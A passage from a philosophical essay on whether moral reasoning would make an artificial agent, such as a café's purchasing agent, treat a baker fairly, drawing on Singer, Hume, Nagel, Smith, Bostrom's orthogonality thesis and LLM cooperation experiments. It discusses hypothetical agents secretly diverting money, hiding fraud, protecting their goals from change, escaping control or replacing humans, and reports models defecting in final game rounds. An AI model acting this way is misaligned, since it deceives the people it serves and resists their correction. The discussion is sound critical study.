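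Reasoning may also get credit for changes that had other causes. Singer draws on Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of race in the United States. Myrdal thought that as people moved around more and discussed moral questions more openly, they found it harder to keep their racial prejudices separate from the general principles they claimed to hold. That is plausible, but segregation ended after Black Americans brought lawsuits, organized boycotts and marched, not because white Americans noticed an inconsistency and corrected it.

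Contact can change people's feelings as well as their arguments. In the 2023 interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Joseph Walker suggested to Singer that impartial ideas have spread along with globalisation. Singer agreed that this is no coincidence and said it may have to do with people understanding one another better and seeing others as more like themselves. If so, sympathy has helped impartial ideas spread, and an artificial agent might have a great deal of information about people without having any sympathy for them.

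The circle has shrunk at times too. Within a few years of the French reform, the Napoleonic Code limited its benefits to foreigners whose own countries gave the French the same rights, and this restriction lasted until 1819. A far worse reversal came in 1935, when Germany, one of the best-educated countries in the world, stripped its Jewish population of citizenship. Singer allows for setbacks, since he claims only that reasoning tends to widen concern unless other forces crush it. This makes his claim hard to test, because a defender can call any reversal an interruption, however long it lasts.

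The treatment of animals, Singer's best-known cause, is a difficult case for his view that reasoning widens moral concern. His 1975 book *Animal Liberation* helped to start a movement, but he told Walker that far more animals were living miserable lives in factory farms in 2023 than when it came out, largely because people in China had become richer and were eating more meat. He told Carroll that perhaps a tenth of Americans say they eat only free-range chickens, although 99.8% of chickens raised for meat in the United States are in factory farms, so an argument can evidently persuade people to say the right thing without changing what they buy.

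### Do evolved beliefs deserve trust?

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues that when a moral intuition is a leftover of evolutionary history, it isn't clear why it should carry any weight. He often uses an example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, and suffer no harm. Most of Haidt's students said this was wrong, but they gave reasons the story had ruled out, such as the risk of disabled children. Singer suspects that they were expressing an inherited aversion.

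The philosopher Sharon Street has turned this kind of argument against anyone who believes in objective moral truth. She argues that evolution has influenced human values in general, not just attitudes to incest. If it did so without regard to moral truth, people's values could be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. A believer could reply that evolution favored ancestors who recognized the truth, but biologists don't need that assumption, because it is enough that some values helped human ancestors have more surviving children.

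In 1981, Singer warned of a similar danger, that such explanations "threaten to discredit too much." He now has a more specific answer, which he developed with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, his co-author on *The Point of View of the Universe*. It starts from Sidgwick's unsolved problem: he thought reason required him to promote everyone's good, but he could not reject the idea that it also required him to promote his own, and the two often conflict. As Singer explained to Walker, evolution easily accounts for the belief that one's own interests have special importance, but not for the belief that a stranger's interests matter just as much, because people who acted on the second belief would have helped strangers survive while reducing their own chances. He concludes that the case for egoism is weaker and that impartial concern is more likely to be a product of reason.

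Walker objected that impartial concern might have evolved culturally, because it helps people cooperate across the world. Singer answered that selection needs some variants to survive and others to disappear, and that there have been no rival humanities. He added that impartiality is still extremely tenuous, as the wars in Ukraine and Sudan show. His reply is good if humanity as a whole is what evolves, but ideas can also spread within humanity. A trading city that treats foreigners fairly may grow rich, and its neighbors may copy it without any group dying out.

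A further problem is that impartial concern needs some view about what is good for people. Singer now thinks it is happiness and the absence of suffering. But we would expect evolution to make animals hate pain whether or not pain is objectively bad. Singer's answer, as he put it to Carroll, is that anyone who takes the broader view and understands what suffering is can see that it is bad. Critics can say that this is another intuition. According to BioEdge's *Peter Singer interviewed about, well, everything*, he admits that he is somewhat less confident in utilitarianism because many intelligent people trust their intuitions more than he does.

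The argument is even weaker when an artificial agent does the reasoning. Singer trusts impartial concern more than self-interest partly because evolution does not explain such concern well. But training easily explains why a language model would produce the answer that everyone's interests count equally, since the model learned from human writing and its developers may have rewarded such answers. An agent that discounted every value its training could explain would have to discount its concern for the baker as well as its pursuit of profit, and it might have no values left to act on.

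### What an artificial agent would start with

In 1981, Singer wrote that we could expect rational, social beings anywhere, even in a remote galaxy, to develop standards that tend toward impartiality. He added that the forces working against this tendency might be much stronger or weaker than in humans. Artificial agents could be the first chance to test this, and they differ from early humans in several ways.

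Artificial agents have no relatives except, at most, copies of the same model, and having the same code doesn't make two programs care about each other. In animals, a gene for helping relatives gets passed on by the relatives it saves. Nothing like this happens when a company installs the same software in two cafés. Reciprocity is more likely to develop, since even simple learning programs can come to cooperate when cooperation is rewarded. But an agent would then cooperate only with partners who can reward or punish it.

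The need to give reasons might be stronger than it ever was in a tribe, because the café's owner can ask her agent to explain every purchase and can keep the answers. But it matters who else can ask. If the agent answers only to her, "this saved you 400 euros" may be enough, though it would not satisfy the baker who lost the money. Holding the agent to its stated reason will also change little unless that reason guided the decision.

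A language model is trained on writing by people in many societies, so it doesn't need a King Darius to show that customs vary. That puts it ahead of where Socrates's neighbors started. But it could draw the relativist's conclusion from this variety as easily as Singer's, and so pay the baker late wherever that is the custom.

These differences would not matter if reasoning alone could produce moral concern. Singer's historical account clearly needs an evolved starting point, because his early humans already cared about some people and depended on the approval of others. But he also says that any rational being can, in principle, come to see that its own interests are no more important than the similar interests of others. He makes this claim without mentioning genes or families, so an artificial agent might be able to reach the same conclusion without humans' evolutionary history.

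But the claim assumes that the agent has interests of its own. When Carroll asked what he would say to a complete egoist, Singer replied that the egoist ignores the fact that other people are like him. This is a powerful reply to a human, who minds his own toothache and has to explain why someone else's should be different. But the café's agent may not feel anything, in which case it can truthfully answer that the baker isn't like it.

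The agent might then conclude that only beings with feelings matter, so the baker matters and the agent's own profit target doesn't. It could also consistently give no weight to anyone's feelings, since that would treat everybody the same. An agent therefore needs some initial concern for the reasoning to extend, though that concern needn't have evolved.

Suppose a designer makes the agent care about the café's owner, so that it avoids wasting her money because she would suffer if the business failed. Someone could then ask it why the baker's suffering doesn't count. It might reasonably answer that it works for the owner. Lawyers also take one side, and people can defend this on impartial grounds because everyone benefits from having someone to represent them. But this defense doesn't cover fraud, so an agent that reasoned this way could keep bargaining hard for the café but would have to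 stop inventing price histories.

Some critics would reject the assumption that an agent without feelings has no interests. BioEdge's *Is the ethics of animal liberation showing its age?* (2025) reports Joseph Moore's argument that restricting interests to beings that can feel pleasure and pain is as arbitrary as favoring one's own species. Moore is mainly concerned with plants and other living things. If a similar argument covered software, the agent would have interests, as the baker does, and Singer's reply to the egoist would apply to it. But the agent's interest in meeting its profit target would then also have a claim to equal consideration, and the baker might lose more from this than she gained.

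### Impartial machines and human survival

Even an agent that followed every step of Singer's argument might not be good for humans. In *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer (2015) writes that, considered impartially, it would not in itself be a catastrophe if some other form of conscious intelligent life replaced humans. He thinks the main question about advanced AI is whether it would promote the well-being of all sentient beings, including itself, rather than whether it is friendly to people.

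He took the same position with Walker, who asked about a future in which AI causes human extinction and artificial beings with far better lives take over. Singer said that people should "wish them luck." He disagreed with the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who had imagined superior aliens deciding that everyone would be better off without humans. Williams thought the right question for humans to ask was "whose side are you on?" Singer compared this to the argument some Russians make that other Russians must support the war in Ukraine because they are Russian.

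The comparison is unfair to Williams in one respect, because a Russian who opposes the war doesn't have to accept the end of everyone he knows. People facing extinction could also object on their own behalf, without claiming that humans are better than other beings. But Singer is right that "they're on our side" is a poor reason for ignoring someone else's suffering.

Singer told Carroll that if two people's happiness is good, the same happiness for four people is twice as good. Suppose a power station can support either a town of 1,000 people or 10,000 conscious digital minds, each as happy as a person. Keeping the town is worth 1,000 happy lives. If driving the people out caused enough misery to cancel out the happiness of 5,000 lives, replacing them would still be worth 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 happy lives. An impartial agent that simply added up happiness would therefore replace them.

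If the digital minds turned out not to be conscious, the same decision would cause all that misery and produce nothing of value. An agent would therefore have to be very confident that the minds were conscious before acting on this kind of calculation, and nobody yet knows how to test for that reliably.

Singer told Carroll that human extinction would be tragic because it would mean losing a future with enormous numbers of happy beings, and that people who make this risk a high priority aren't obviously wrong. But he has mixed feelings about spending money to prevent an AI takeover, because it is so hard to know what would work. He is more confident about efforts to reduce poverty and factory farming, and he sees nuclear war and bioterrorism as risks that people can do more to influence.

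An impartial agent could also be a problem for the baker in much more ordinary dealings. Singer and de Lazari-Radek defend Sidgwick's idea that it is sometimes right to break a generally accepted rule, but only if the act stays secret. If people found out, they would lose confidence in the rule, which could do more harm than the act did good. Williams called the idea "government house" morality, after colonial officials who made simple rules for the local people and privately exempted themselves. Singer told Walker that the colonial arrogance isn't essential to the idea.

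An agent that notices 400 euros missing from the retiring baker's last invoice could keep quiet and send the money to a charity that provides malaria nets, where it would probably do more good than in her bank account. Singer could reply that utilitarians should usually keep to honest rules rather than calculate afresh each time. But his reason for keeping to them here would depend partly on the chance of getting caught, which falls as the agent gets better at hiding things. The agent also couldn't explain its decision to the baker without ruining the plan, although Singer's account of moral progress begins with people who had to give each other reasons they could accept.

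## Whether reasoning can supply a moral motive

Suppose the café's agent has followed Singer's argument for widening moral concern and accepts that the baker's interests count as much as the café's. It then finds the 400 euros missing from her last invoice and concludes that, from an impartial standpoint, she should have the money. Paying her is a further step, and philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about whether a conclusion like this could motivate anyone to take it.

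### Hume's argument

Hume thought that no conclusion could do this alone. His argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) runs roughly as follows:

1. Reason discovers only how ideas are related, as in mathematics, or what the world is like, including what causes what.
2. No discovery of either kind moves people to act unless it bears on something they already want or want to avoid.
3. So reason alone never moves anyone to act.

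An agent can calculate that a baker's invoice is 400 euros short and know from experience that she will struggle without the money. But it won't pay her unless it cares about her, its debts or something else that paying would serve. Hume said that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He still considered this preference unacceptable, and thought people would condemn it because of feelings such as sympathy, which nearly all humans share.

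Hume added that moral convictions move people, and inferred that these convictions can't come from reason alone. Someone could accept the three steps above but reject this addition, by saying that reason discovers moral truths but these truths don't move some people. On either view, the agent needs some concern that reasoning didn't give it.

### The sensible knave

In the *Enquiry* of 1751, Hume imagines a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is a good general rule but thinks the wisest person follows it and takes advantage of the exceptions. He pays his debts, keeps his word and cheats only when he can do it safely. The retiring baker's invoice is the kind of exception he looks for.

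Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfies someone who thinks this way. He points out that knaves tend to overestimate their cunning, give in to temptation and get caught. He also says that an honest person has peace of mind and a good opinion of himself, which are worth more than anything the knave could steal.

The warning about getting caught has some force against an overconfident agent. Suppose a fraud gains it 400 euros and discovery would cost it 12,000 euros in lost business. An agent that puts the chance of discovery at 2% expects to come out 160 euros ahead. If the true chance is 5%, the expected result is a loss of 200 euros. Better reasoning would correct this error, but the agent would still be a knave, with a more accurate estimate of the risk. The appeal to peace of mind is weaker still, because a purchasing agent may have no conscience to trouble it.

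### Reasons that depend on what someone wants

Bernard Williams developed Hume's idea into an account of reasons for action. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argues that a person has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives they already have.

On Williams's view, a person can want to do something without having a reason to do it. His example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. The man has no reason to drink it, because his desire to do so depends on the false belief that it is gin. Deliberation can also involve imagination, which may show someone that they want something they had never considered. Williams's view therefore allows reasoning to change people a great deal, as long as it starts from something they care about.

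Singer explained to Walker the opposing view that some reasons are external, meaning they apply to people whatever their plans. A plan to write a book gives only its author a reason to start writing, but Singer thinks everyone has an external reason to reduce suffering. Williams thought that people who tell a callous man he has such a reason are bluffing. In his view, they can truthfully call the man cruel, but if nothing the man cares about could lead him to be kinder, he hasn't overlooked a reason.

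If the café's agent wants only profit, on Williams's account it has no reason to pay the baker once honesty stops being profitable. If it also has some concern for people who depend on it, it may have a reason to pay that it hasn't noticed, and an argument could help it notice.

Philippa Foot argued in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972) that the fact that moral rules apply to everyone doesn't show that everyone has reason to follow them. A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do if they want a certain result, such as taking the early train to arrive by noon. Kant thought moral requirements were categorical, meaning that they bind people whatever they want. Foot observed that rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. A guest who doesn't care about table manners can still have bad ones, but this alone doesn't give him a reason to improve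 them.

Foot didn't think morality was weaker for depending on what people happen to care about. Citizens defended Leningrad through the siege because they loved the city, and it didn't trouble them that their resistance depended on others happening to share that love. She thought people could likewise act justly because they cared about justice, as volunteers rather than conscripts.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot rejected her earlier view and argued that acting justly is part of reasoning well for a human being, much as deep roots are part of being a good oak. Because this argument relies on what humans need to live well together, it is unclear what it would imply for software, which has no natural way of life.

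### The amoralist

An amoralist judges correctly that an act is wrong but doesn't care. If such a person is possible, an agent could reason perfectly about morality and remain unmoved by its conclusions.

Some philosophers deny that the amoralist really makes moral judgments. R. M. Hare thought that people sometimes use "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean only what others call wrong. An agent that says underpaying the baker is wrong might only be reporting local opinion, as an atheist can report which foods a religion forbids.

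This description is plausible for an agent that merely repeats what people have said, but less plausible for one that can judge new cases. Suppose an agent spots an unfair term in a contract that nobody has discussed, explains why the term is unfair, and changes its verdict when it learns that the baker asked for the term herself. The agent seems to be making its own judgment, even if it then enforces the unfair term.

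A severely depressed man may know that he ought to visit a sick friend but no longer feel any motivation to go. It would be strange to say that he has stopped believing he ought to. Michael Smith, whose theory links moral judgment to motivation, allows for such cases by claiming only that moral judgments motivate people insofar as they are practically rational. On this view, an artificial amoralist would have a defect of reason, though the defect might never affect its ability to buy and sell.

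### Nagel's argument from prudence

Thomas Nagel tried to show that reasoning can create a motive. His argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) begins with concern for one's own future. A woman who will need Italian on a trip to Rome has a reason to start learning it now, even if she doesn't yet want to speak it. A Humean can reply that she must now want her future to go well. Nagel accepts that she has this desire but thinks she has it because she recognizes the reason, so the desire can't explain where the reason came from.

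He thinks she can recognize it because she sees the present as just one time among others. Someone who knew he would be in agony tomorrow but saw no reason today to prevent it would be failing to treat his future as fully real.

Nagel then applies the same reasoning to other people. Each person is just one among many who are equally real. If someone steps on your foot, you think your pain gives him a reason to move, rather than merely wishing he would. But the pain would be just as bad if it were someone else's, so when you step on someone's foot, his pain gives you a reason to move too. Nagel thinks anyone who denies this can't make the same judgment about himself from outside as he makes from inside.

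The step from prudence to altruism is the hardest to defend, because the woman will be in Rome herself, but the baker will never be the café's agent. An egoist can accept that the baker is fully real, and that her loss gives her a reason to complain, and still hold that each person has reason to look after only themselves. This principle applies to everyone, so the egoist isn't claiming to be special. Nagel later accepted that some reasons a person has don't automatically become reasons for everyone.

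Even the first step of Nagel's argument is doubtful for an artificial agent. Suppose an agent's owner rewards it only for today's profit, and it saves 10 euros today by skipping a repair that will cost 50 next month. Nagel could call this irrational, but the agent may have predicted the repair bill exactly. It is not obviously treating next month as unreal, since it was never built to care about next month.

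### What a rational agent would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith offers a different account of how reasoning can produce a motive. He proposes that what people have reason to do is what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, meaning that they had all the relevant information, no false beliefs and a coherent set of desires. When they judge an act right, they believe that their fully rational selves would want them to do it.

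Suppose the agent believes that a fully rational version of itself would want it to pay the baker, but it has no desire to pay her. Smith thinks a rational agent tends to remove this mismatch between belief and desire by acquiring the desire. A belief could then produce a new motive, even though Smith agrees with Hume that every action needs a desire.

Smith's theory depends on all fully rational agents wanting the same things in the same circumstances, because otherwise there would be no single answer about what is right. Smith hopes they would, and notes that moral argument has already helped to settle fierce disputes, such as those over slavery and women's rights.

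But humans start with similar needs and feelings, which may be why argument leads them to agree. An agent that starts with only the desire to lower the café's costs already has a coherent set of desires. More information would make it better at lowering costs, but coherence doesn't require it to care about bakers. Smith can reply that such an agent isn't fully rational because its desires lack a good justification. He then has to explain what makes a justification good without assuming that it is a moral one.

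An engineer could avoid the dispute by giving the agent a standing desire to do whatever it concludes is right, so that its moral reasoning guides its conduct. Smith objects to this as a picture of human goodness. He argues that good people care directly about their friends and about honesty, and that someone who cares only about doing the right thing has made a fetish of it. The baker might not mind this motive in the agent if it reaches the right conclusion, but the agent would act just as firmly on a mistaken one.

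### Whether the unmoved agent has understood

Another reply is that anyone who remains unmoved hasn't fully understood the situation. The philosopher John McDowell argued in the late 1970s that a kind person sees another's distress differently from someone who is indifferent to it. On this view, the kind person is moved by seeing the distress this way, not by a desire added to facts that both people grasp.

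The claim that an agent unmoved by someone's suffering doesn't fully understand it has some plausibility. Someone who has never been in pain may know that burns hurt and still miss what matters about them. But the claim becomes empty if being moved is the only test of understanding. Suppose the agent can predict how a baker will feel about losing her savings, describe her worry in words she recognizes, and tell which news would comfort her, as con artists often can with their victims. If the agent still doesn't care, a defender of the claim needs to say what it has failed to grasp.

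### Singer on why anyone should act morally

Singer argues throughout *Practical Ethics* (1979) that ethics requires an impartial point of view. In the last chapter, on the question "Why act morally?", he concedes that reason doesn't require everyone to adopt this point of view, so a consistent egoist need not be making a mistake.

He therefore offers the egoist a different kind of reason. People who aim only at their own happiness often fail to find it, because happiness tends to come from pursuing something else. He suggests that psychopaths seem to get bored and drift because they lack long-term purposes. Many reflective people want their lives to have a larger meaning, and an ethical life offers a purpose they are less likely to outgrow than a hobby such as stamp collecting.

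Singer admits that this won't give everyone an overwhelming reason to act morally, and that society will probably always need laws and social pressure. He is right to be cautious, since some selfish people seem content. His advice also gives little reason to act morally to a purchasing agent that doesn't get bored or look for meaning.

Singer's later belief in objective moral truth changes his answer. When he spoke to Walker, he sided with Derek Parfit against Williams. If suffering gives everyone a reason to reduce it, an agent that ignores the baker is mistaken about its reasons, whatever it wants. Singer's evolutionary argument against egoism also weakens the case for a competing reason to put oneself first. Parfit was less demanding, and on Singer's account he held that it may not be irrational to avoid a significant harm to oneself even when accepting it would bring a stranger a slightly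 greater benefit.

Singer's new position strengthens the claim that reason commits every agent to morality much more than it strengthens the claim that every reasoning agent will become moral. Williams, a brilliant philosopher, heard Parfit argue for external reasons many times and was never persuaded. An agent might also accept that it has an external reason to pay the baker and still not pay her.

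### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applied the separation of reasoning and motivation to machines. His orthogonality thesis, proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi forever.

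He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A powerful planner can serve any goal, just as a good map can guide an ambulance or a getaway car. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal in memory, and an agent that wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long.

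Hume's view supports the thesis, because if beliefs can't motivate, no amount of knowledge guarantees a particular goal. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might acquire moral beliefs that motivate it but also have other desires strong enough to override them. A highly intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

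He also distinguishes intelligence from any richer kind of rationality. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, an agent could miss moral truths that any fully rational being would see and still be very good at getting what it wants.

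*The domain of orthogonality*, a forum essay, disputes this, arguing that if moral truths are self-motivating, many combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. That would follow if becoming highly intelligent inevitably involved grasping those truths. Bostrom answers that an agent might lack the faculty needed to grasp them, and it is hard to see why planning a year of bread deliveries, or even a war, would require that faculty.

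The thesis undermines the hope that making machines more capable will be enough to make them moral. It doesn't refute Kantian attempts to derive morality from rational agency, because a Kantian can say that Bostrom's clever sand-counter is irrational.

### From what is possible to what is likely

The orthogonality thesis doesn't show which goals artificial agents are likely to have, just as an oven's temperature range doesn't show which temperatures bakers usually use. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't mean that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy.

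*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim about possibility and then using it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. The criticism is fair when people do reason that way. The abstract of *Arguing orthogonality, published form* goes somewhat further than Bostrom, claiming that if humans can build AI systems as intelligent as themselves, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals. That is still a claim about what people could build, and what they will build depends on what they want, what their methods produce and how well they can check the result.

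In 2012, Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Language models complicate this comparison because their training text gives them a detailed picture of what people value, and further training rewards them for being helpful. This makes moral behavior more likely than a randomly chosen goal would. But this training doesn't show that the models care about the values they can describe, or that they will keep behaving well when an owner tells them to maximize profit.

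Bostrom also describes how dealing with others could change an agent's final goals. Partners may refuse to trust an agent unless it can prove that it will keep its commitments. The agent might then make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. This resembles Gauthier's argument for becoming a constrained maximiser and has the same weakness. The agent has no reason to change for the sake of someone who can't inspect it, such as a baker.

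In most other circumstances, an agent has a reason to protect its goals from change. If the purchasing agent came to care about suppliers, it would spend more on them, and the café's profits would fall. An agent that now cares only about profit therefore has a reason to avoid any reflection that might lead it to care about suppliers. People often let their values drift, perhaps because, as Bostrom suggests, they don't know precisely what those values are.

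Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticise the use of the orthogonality thesis to support warnings about human extinction. The first premise of the standard argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of choosing means to given ends. If so, the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if both use the same meaning.

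The distinction matters because human intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A machine with this kind of general intelligence might wonder why it was counting sand. But it would have to judge the goal by some standard, and if its only standard was how much sand it had counted, the goal would meet it. A machine might also escape human control through instrumental skill alone, if it was better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

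### Models that think before they choose

Experiments can show how extra reasoning affects current language models. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested GPT-4o in a public goods game. Four players each have 100 points and can keep them or put them in a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 points from their own contribution, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

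GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again also cut cooperation by more than half.

They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive double. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

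| Models compared | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 | 96 |

Cooperation fell in all four comparisons, but by very different amounts. It fell least for DeepSeek, which hardly cooperated to begin with, and for Claude, the only model tested with reasoning both on and off. The other comparisons were between two different models, which may also differ in other ways, such as their training.

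Selfish reasoning also lowered earnings when everyone used it. In a ten-round public goods game, groups of only GPT-4o agents earned more than five times as much as groups of only o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and the partners gradually contributed less.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier study. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or less.

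However, their results don't show that more reasoning always means less cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens on its low reasoning setting, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. This upward trend is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, though it is uncertain because the last figure comes from a single run.

Later tests on newer models gave even more mixed results. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and averaged their cooperation over ten games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one (36.6% versus 31.0%). A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than whether it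 used reasoning.

### Cooperation in the last round

In these experiments, the final round of a game is most like the retiring baker's situation, because nobody can reward or punish what a player does there. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The three models cooperated at similar rates overall, between 52% and 57%. But in the final round against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if it had been told that the partner was cooperative, and was less consistent if told the opposite.

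GPT-5.2 therefore behaved like the sensible knave. Affonso found the same pattern in Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, which was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56% of ninth rounds and 57% of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, though he accepts that they may simply not be inclined to reason backward from the end of the game. He ran only one trial for each combination of game and opponent with the most advanced models.

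These results show that a reasoning model need not become a knave, but not that reasoning made Claude cooperate. De Melo and colleagues point out that their newer models differ from older ones in training and size as well as in how much they reason.

### Why a game says little about moral reasoning

Keeping points in a laboratory game may not be selfish in any morally important sense, because no one suffers a real loss when a model defects. A model that recognizes the prisoner's dilemma may also treat the prompt as an exam question and give the textbook answer. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the decision into steps, one of the plans it wrote ended with a step to ensure its self-interest, although its instructions had given it no such goal. The model may have used the extra steps to work out what kind of exercise it was doing rather than what it owed the other players.

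Cooperation isn't good evidence of moral reasoning either. de Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the partner does. Newer models cooperated every time, but older models did so only about 60% of the time, so some of the older models' choices in other games probably reflected confusion rather than kindness or greed.

The same model can also look generous in one experiment and selfish in another. With explicit reasoning turned off, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), however much of the game's history it could see. It was also the most generous contributor in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game. Yet in Affonso's games it cooperated only 20% of the time, and it cooperated more often after a partner had cheated than after one had cooperated. This behavior is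 hard to describe as a stable attitude to other people.

Models' explanations of their choices offer some further evidence, although they may not describe what produced those choices. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents worked on a shared task in which they could help one another without any loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 used terms related to leverage and bargaining positions 373 times, though the task involved no market. This looks more like a habit of treating others as competitors than a correct calculation of self-interest.

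The generous models' stated reasons were sometimes selfish too. When Llama 3.3 70B contributed all its tokens in one round, its explanation was that this would raise its own payoff and might influence how others rewarded or punished it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating such behavior as evidence of moral reasoning.

Reasoning can produce cooperation without concern for the other player. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and all but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them. At 100% similarity, six of the nine always cooperated. If two players are certain to make the same choice, each does better when both cooperate. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoffs and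 rarely mentioned the good of both players.

A better test would keep the payoffs the same and change the moral facts. In one version, the partner's points could pay a baker's rent. In another, they could belong to a program that deletes them afterward, and in a third, to an accomplice in a price-fixing scheme. A purely strategic agent would play all three the same way. An agent that responded to moral considerations should protect the baker's rent even in the last round and be willing to betray the price-fixer. If it did this more reliably after thinking for longer, reasoning would be helping it act on a concern for people like the baker, though the concern itself might still have come from its training text.

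## Deriving morality from rational agency

A defender of "must" in the strict sense can't rely on concerns that an agent happened to pick up in training. The most ambitious argument for this reading is that an agent commits itself to moral norms simply by pursuing any goal, whether profit or grains of sand. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism, because it derives moral requirements from what constitutes an agent. If the argument works, moral norms bind the café's agent whatever goals its owner has given it.

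### Kant's two tests

Immanuel Kant thought that people act on maxims, principles that join an act to the end it serves. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1996) uses an example from Plato to show why the fit between act and end matters. A man looking after someone's weapon does wrong if he refuses to return it because he wants it for himself, but he does right if he refuses because the owner has gone mad and may hurt someone.

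Under Kant's first test, you may act only on a maxim that you could will everyone to follow. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives the example of a man who steals a watch from an open display because he would like a new one and can get away with it. He can't rationally believe that he would still get away with it if everyone stole watches for those reasons. The café's agent fails the test in the same way if it keeps the retiring baker's 400 euros because she won't notice. If every buyer did this, bakers would double-check their last invoices.

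The test has a loophole for agents with rare abilities. Suppose a payments company investigates only when it loses more than 10,000 euros in a month, and only three agents are clever enough to exploit a flaw in its software. If each takes 2,000 euros, the company loses 6,000 and doesn't investigate, so the trick works even when every agent capable of it uses it. With a thousand such agents, the company would lose 2 million euros and investigate, and the trick would fail. This version of the test therefore constrains an agent less as its abilities become more unusual, which is a problem if the agent is a superintelligence.

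Kant's second test closes the loophole by requiring people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard explains in *Fellow Creatures* that Kant identifies humanity with rational nature. A customer who buys bread uses the baker as a means, but she has agreed to the sale. A customer who hides her mistake uses her merely as a means, because she can't agree to something she doesn't know about. The payments fraud fails the test for the same reason.

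Risse summarizes Kant's argument for why an agent must care about anyone's rational nature: things have value only because rational beings choose them, so anyone who values anything must value the capacity to choose, which other rational beings also have. Two twentieth-century philosophers tried to supply the missing steps in this argument.

### Gewirth's argument from having a purpose

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, published his version in *Reason and Morality* (1978). With small changes of wording, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* presents it like this, from the agent's own point of view:

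1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that it is worth achieving.
3. I can't generally succeed in any purpose without freedom and well-being.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So other people ought not to interfere with my having them, which means that I have a right to them.
6. My sufficient reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
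7. So I must grant every agent a right to freedom and well-being.

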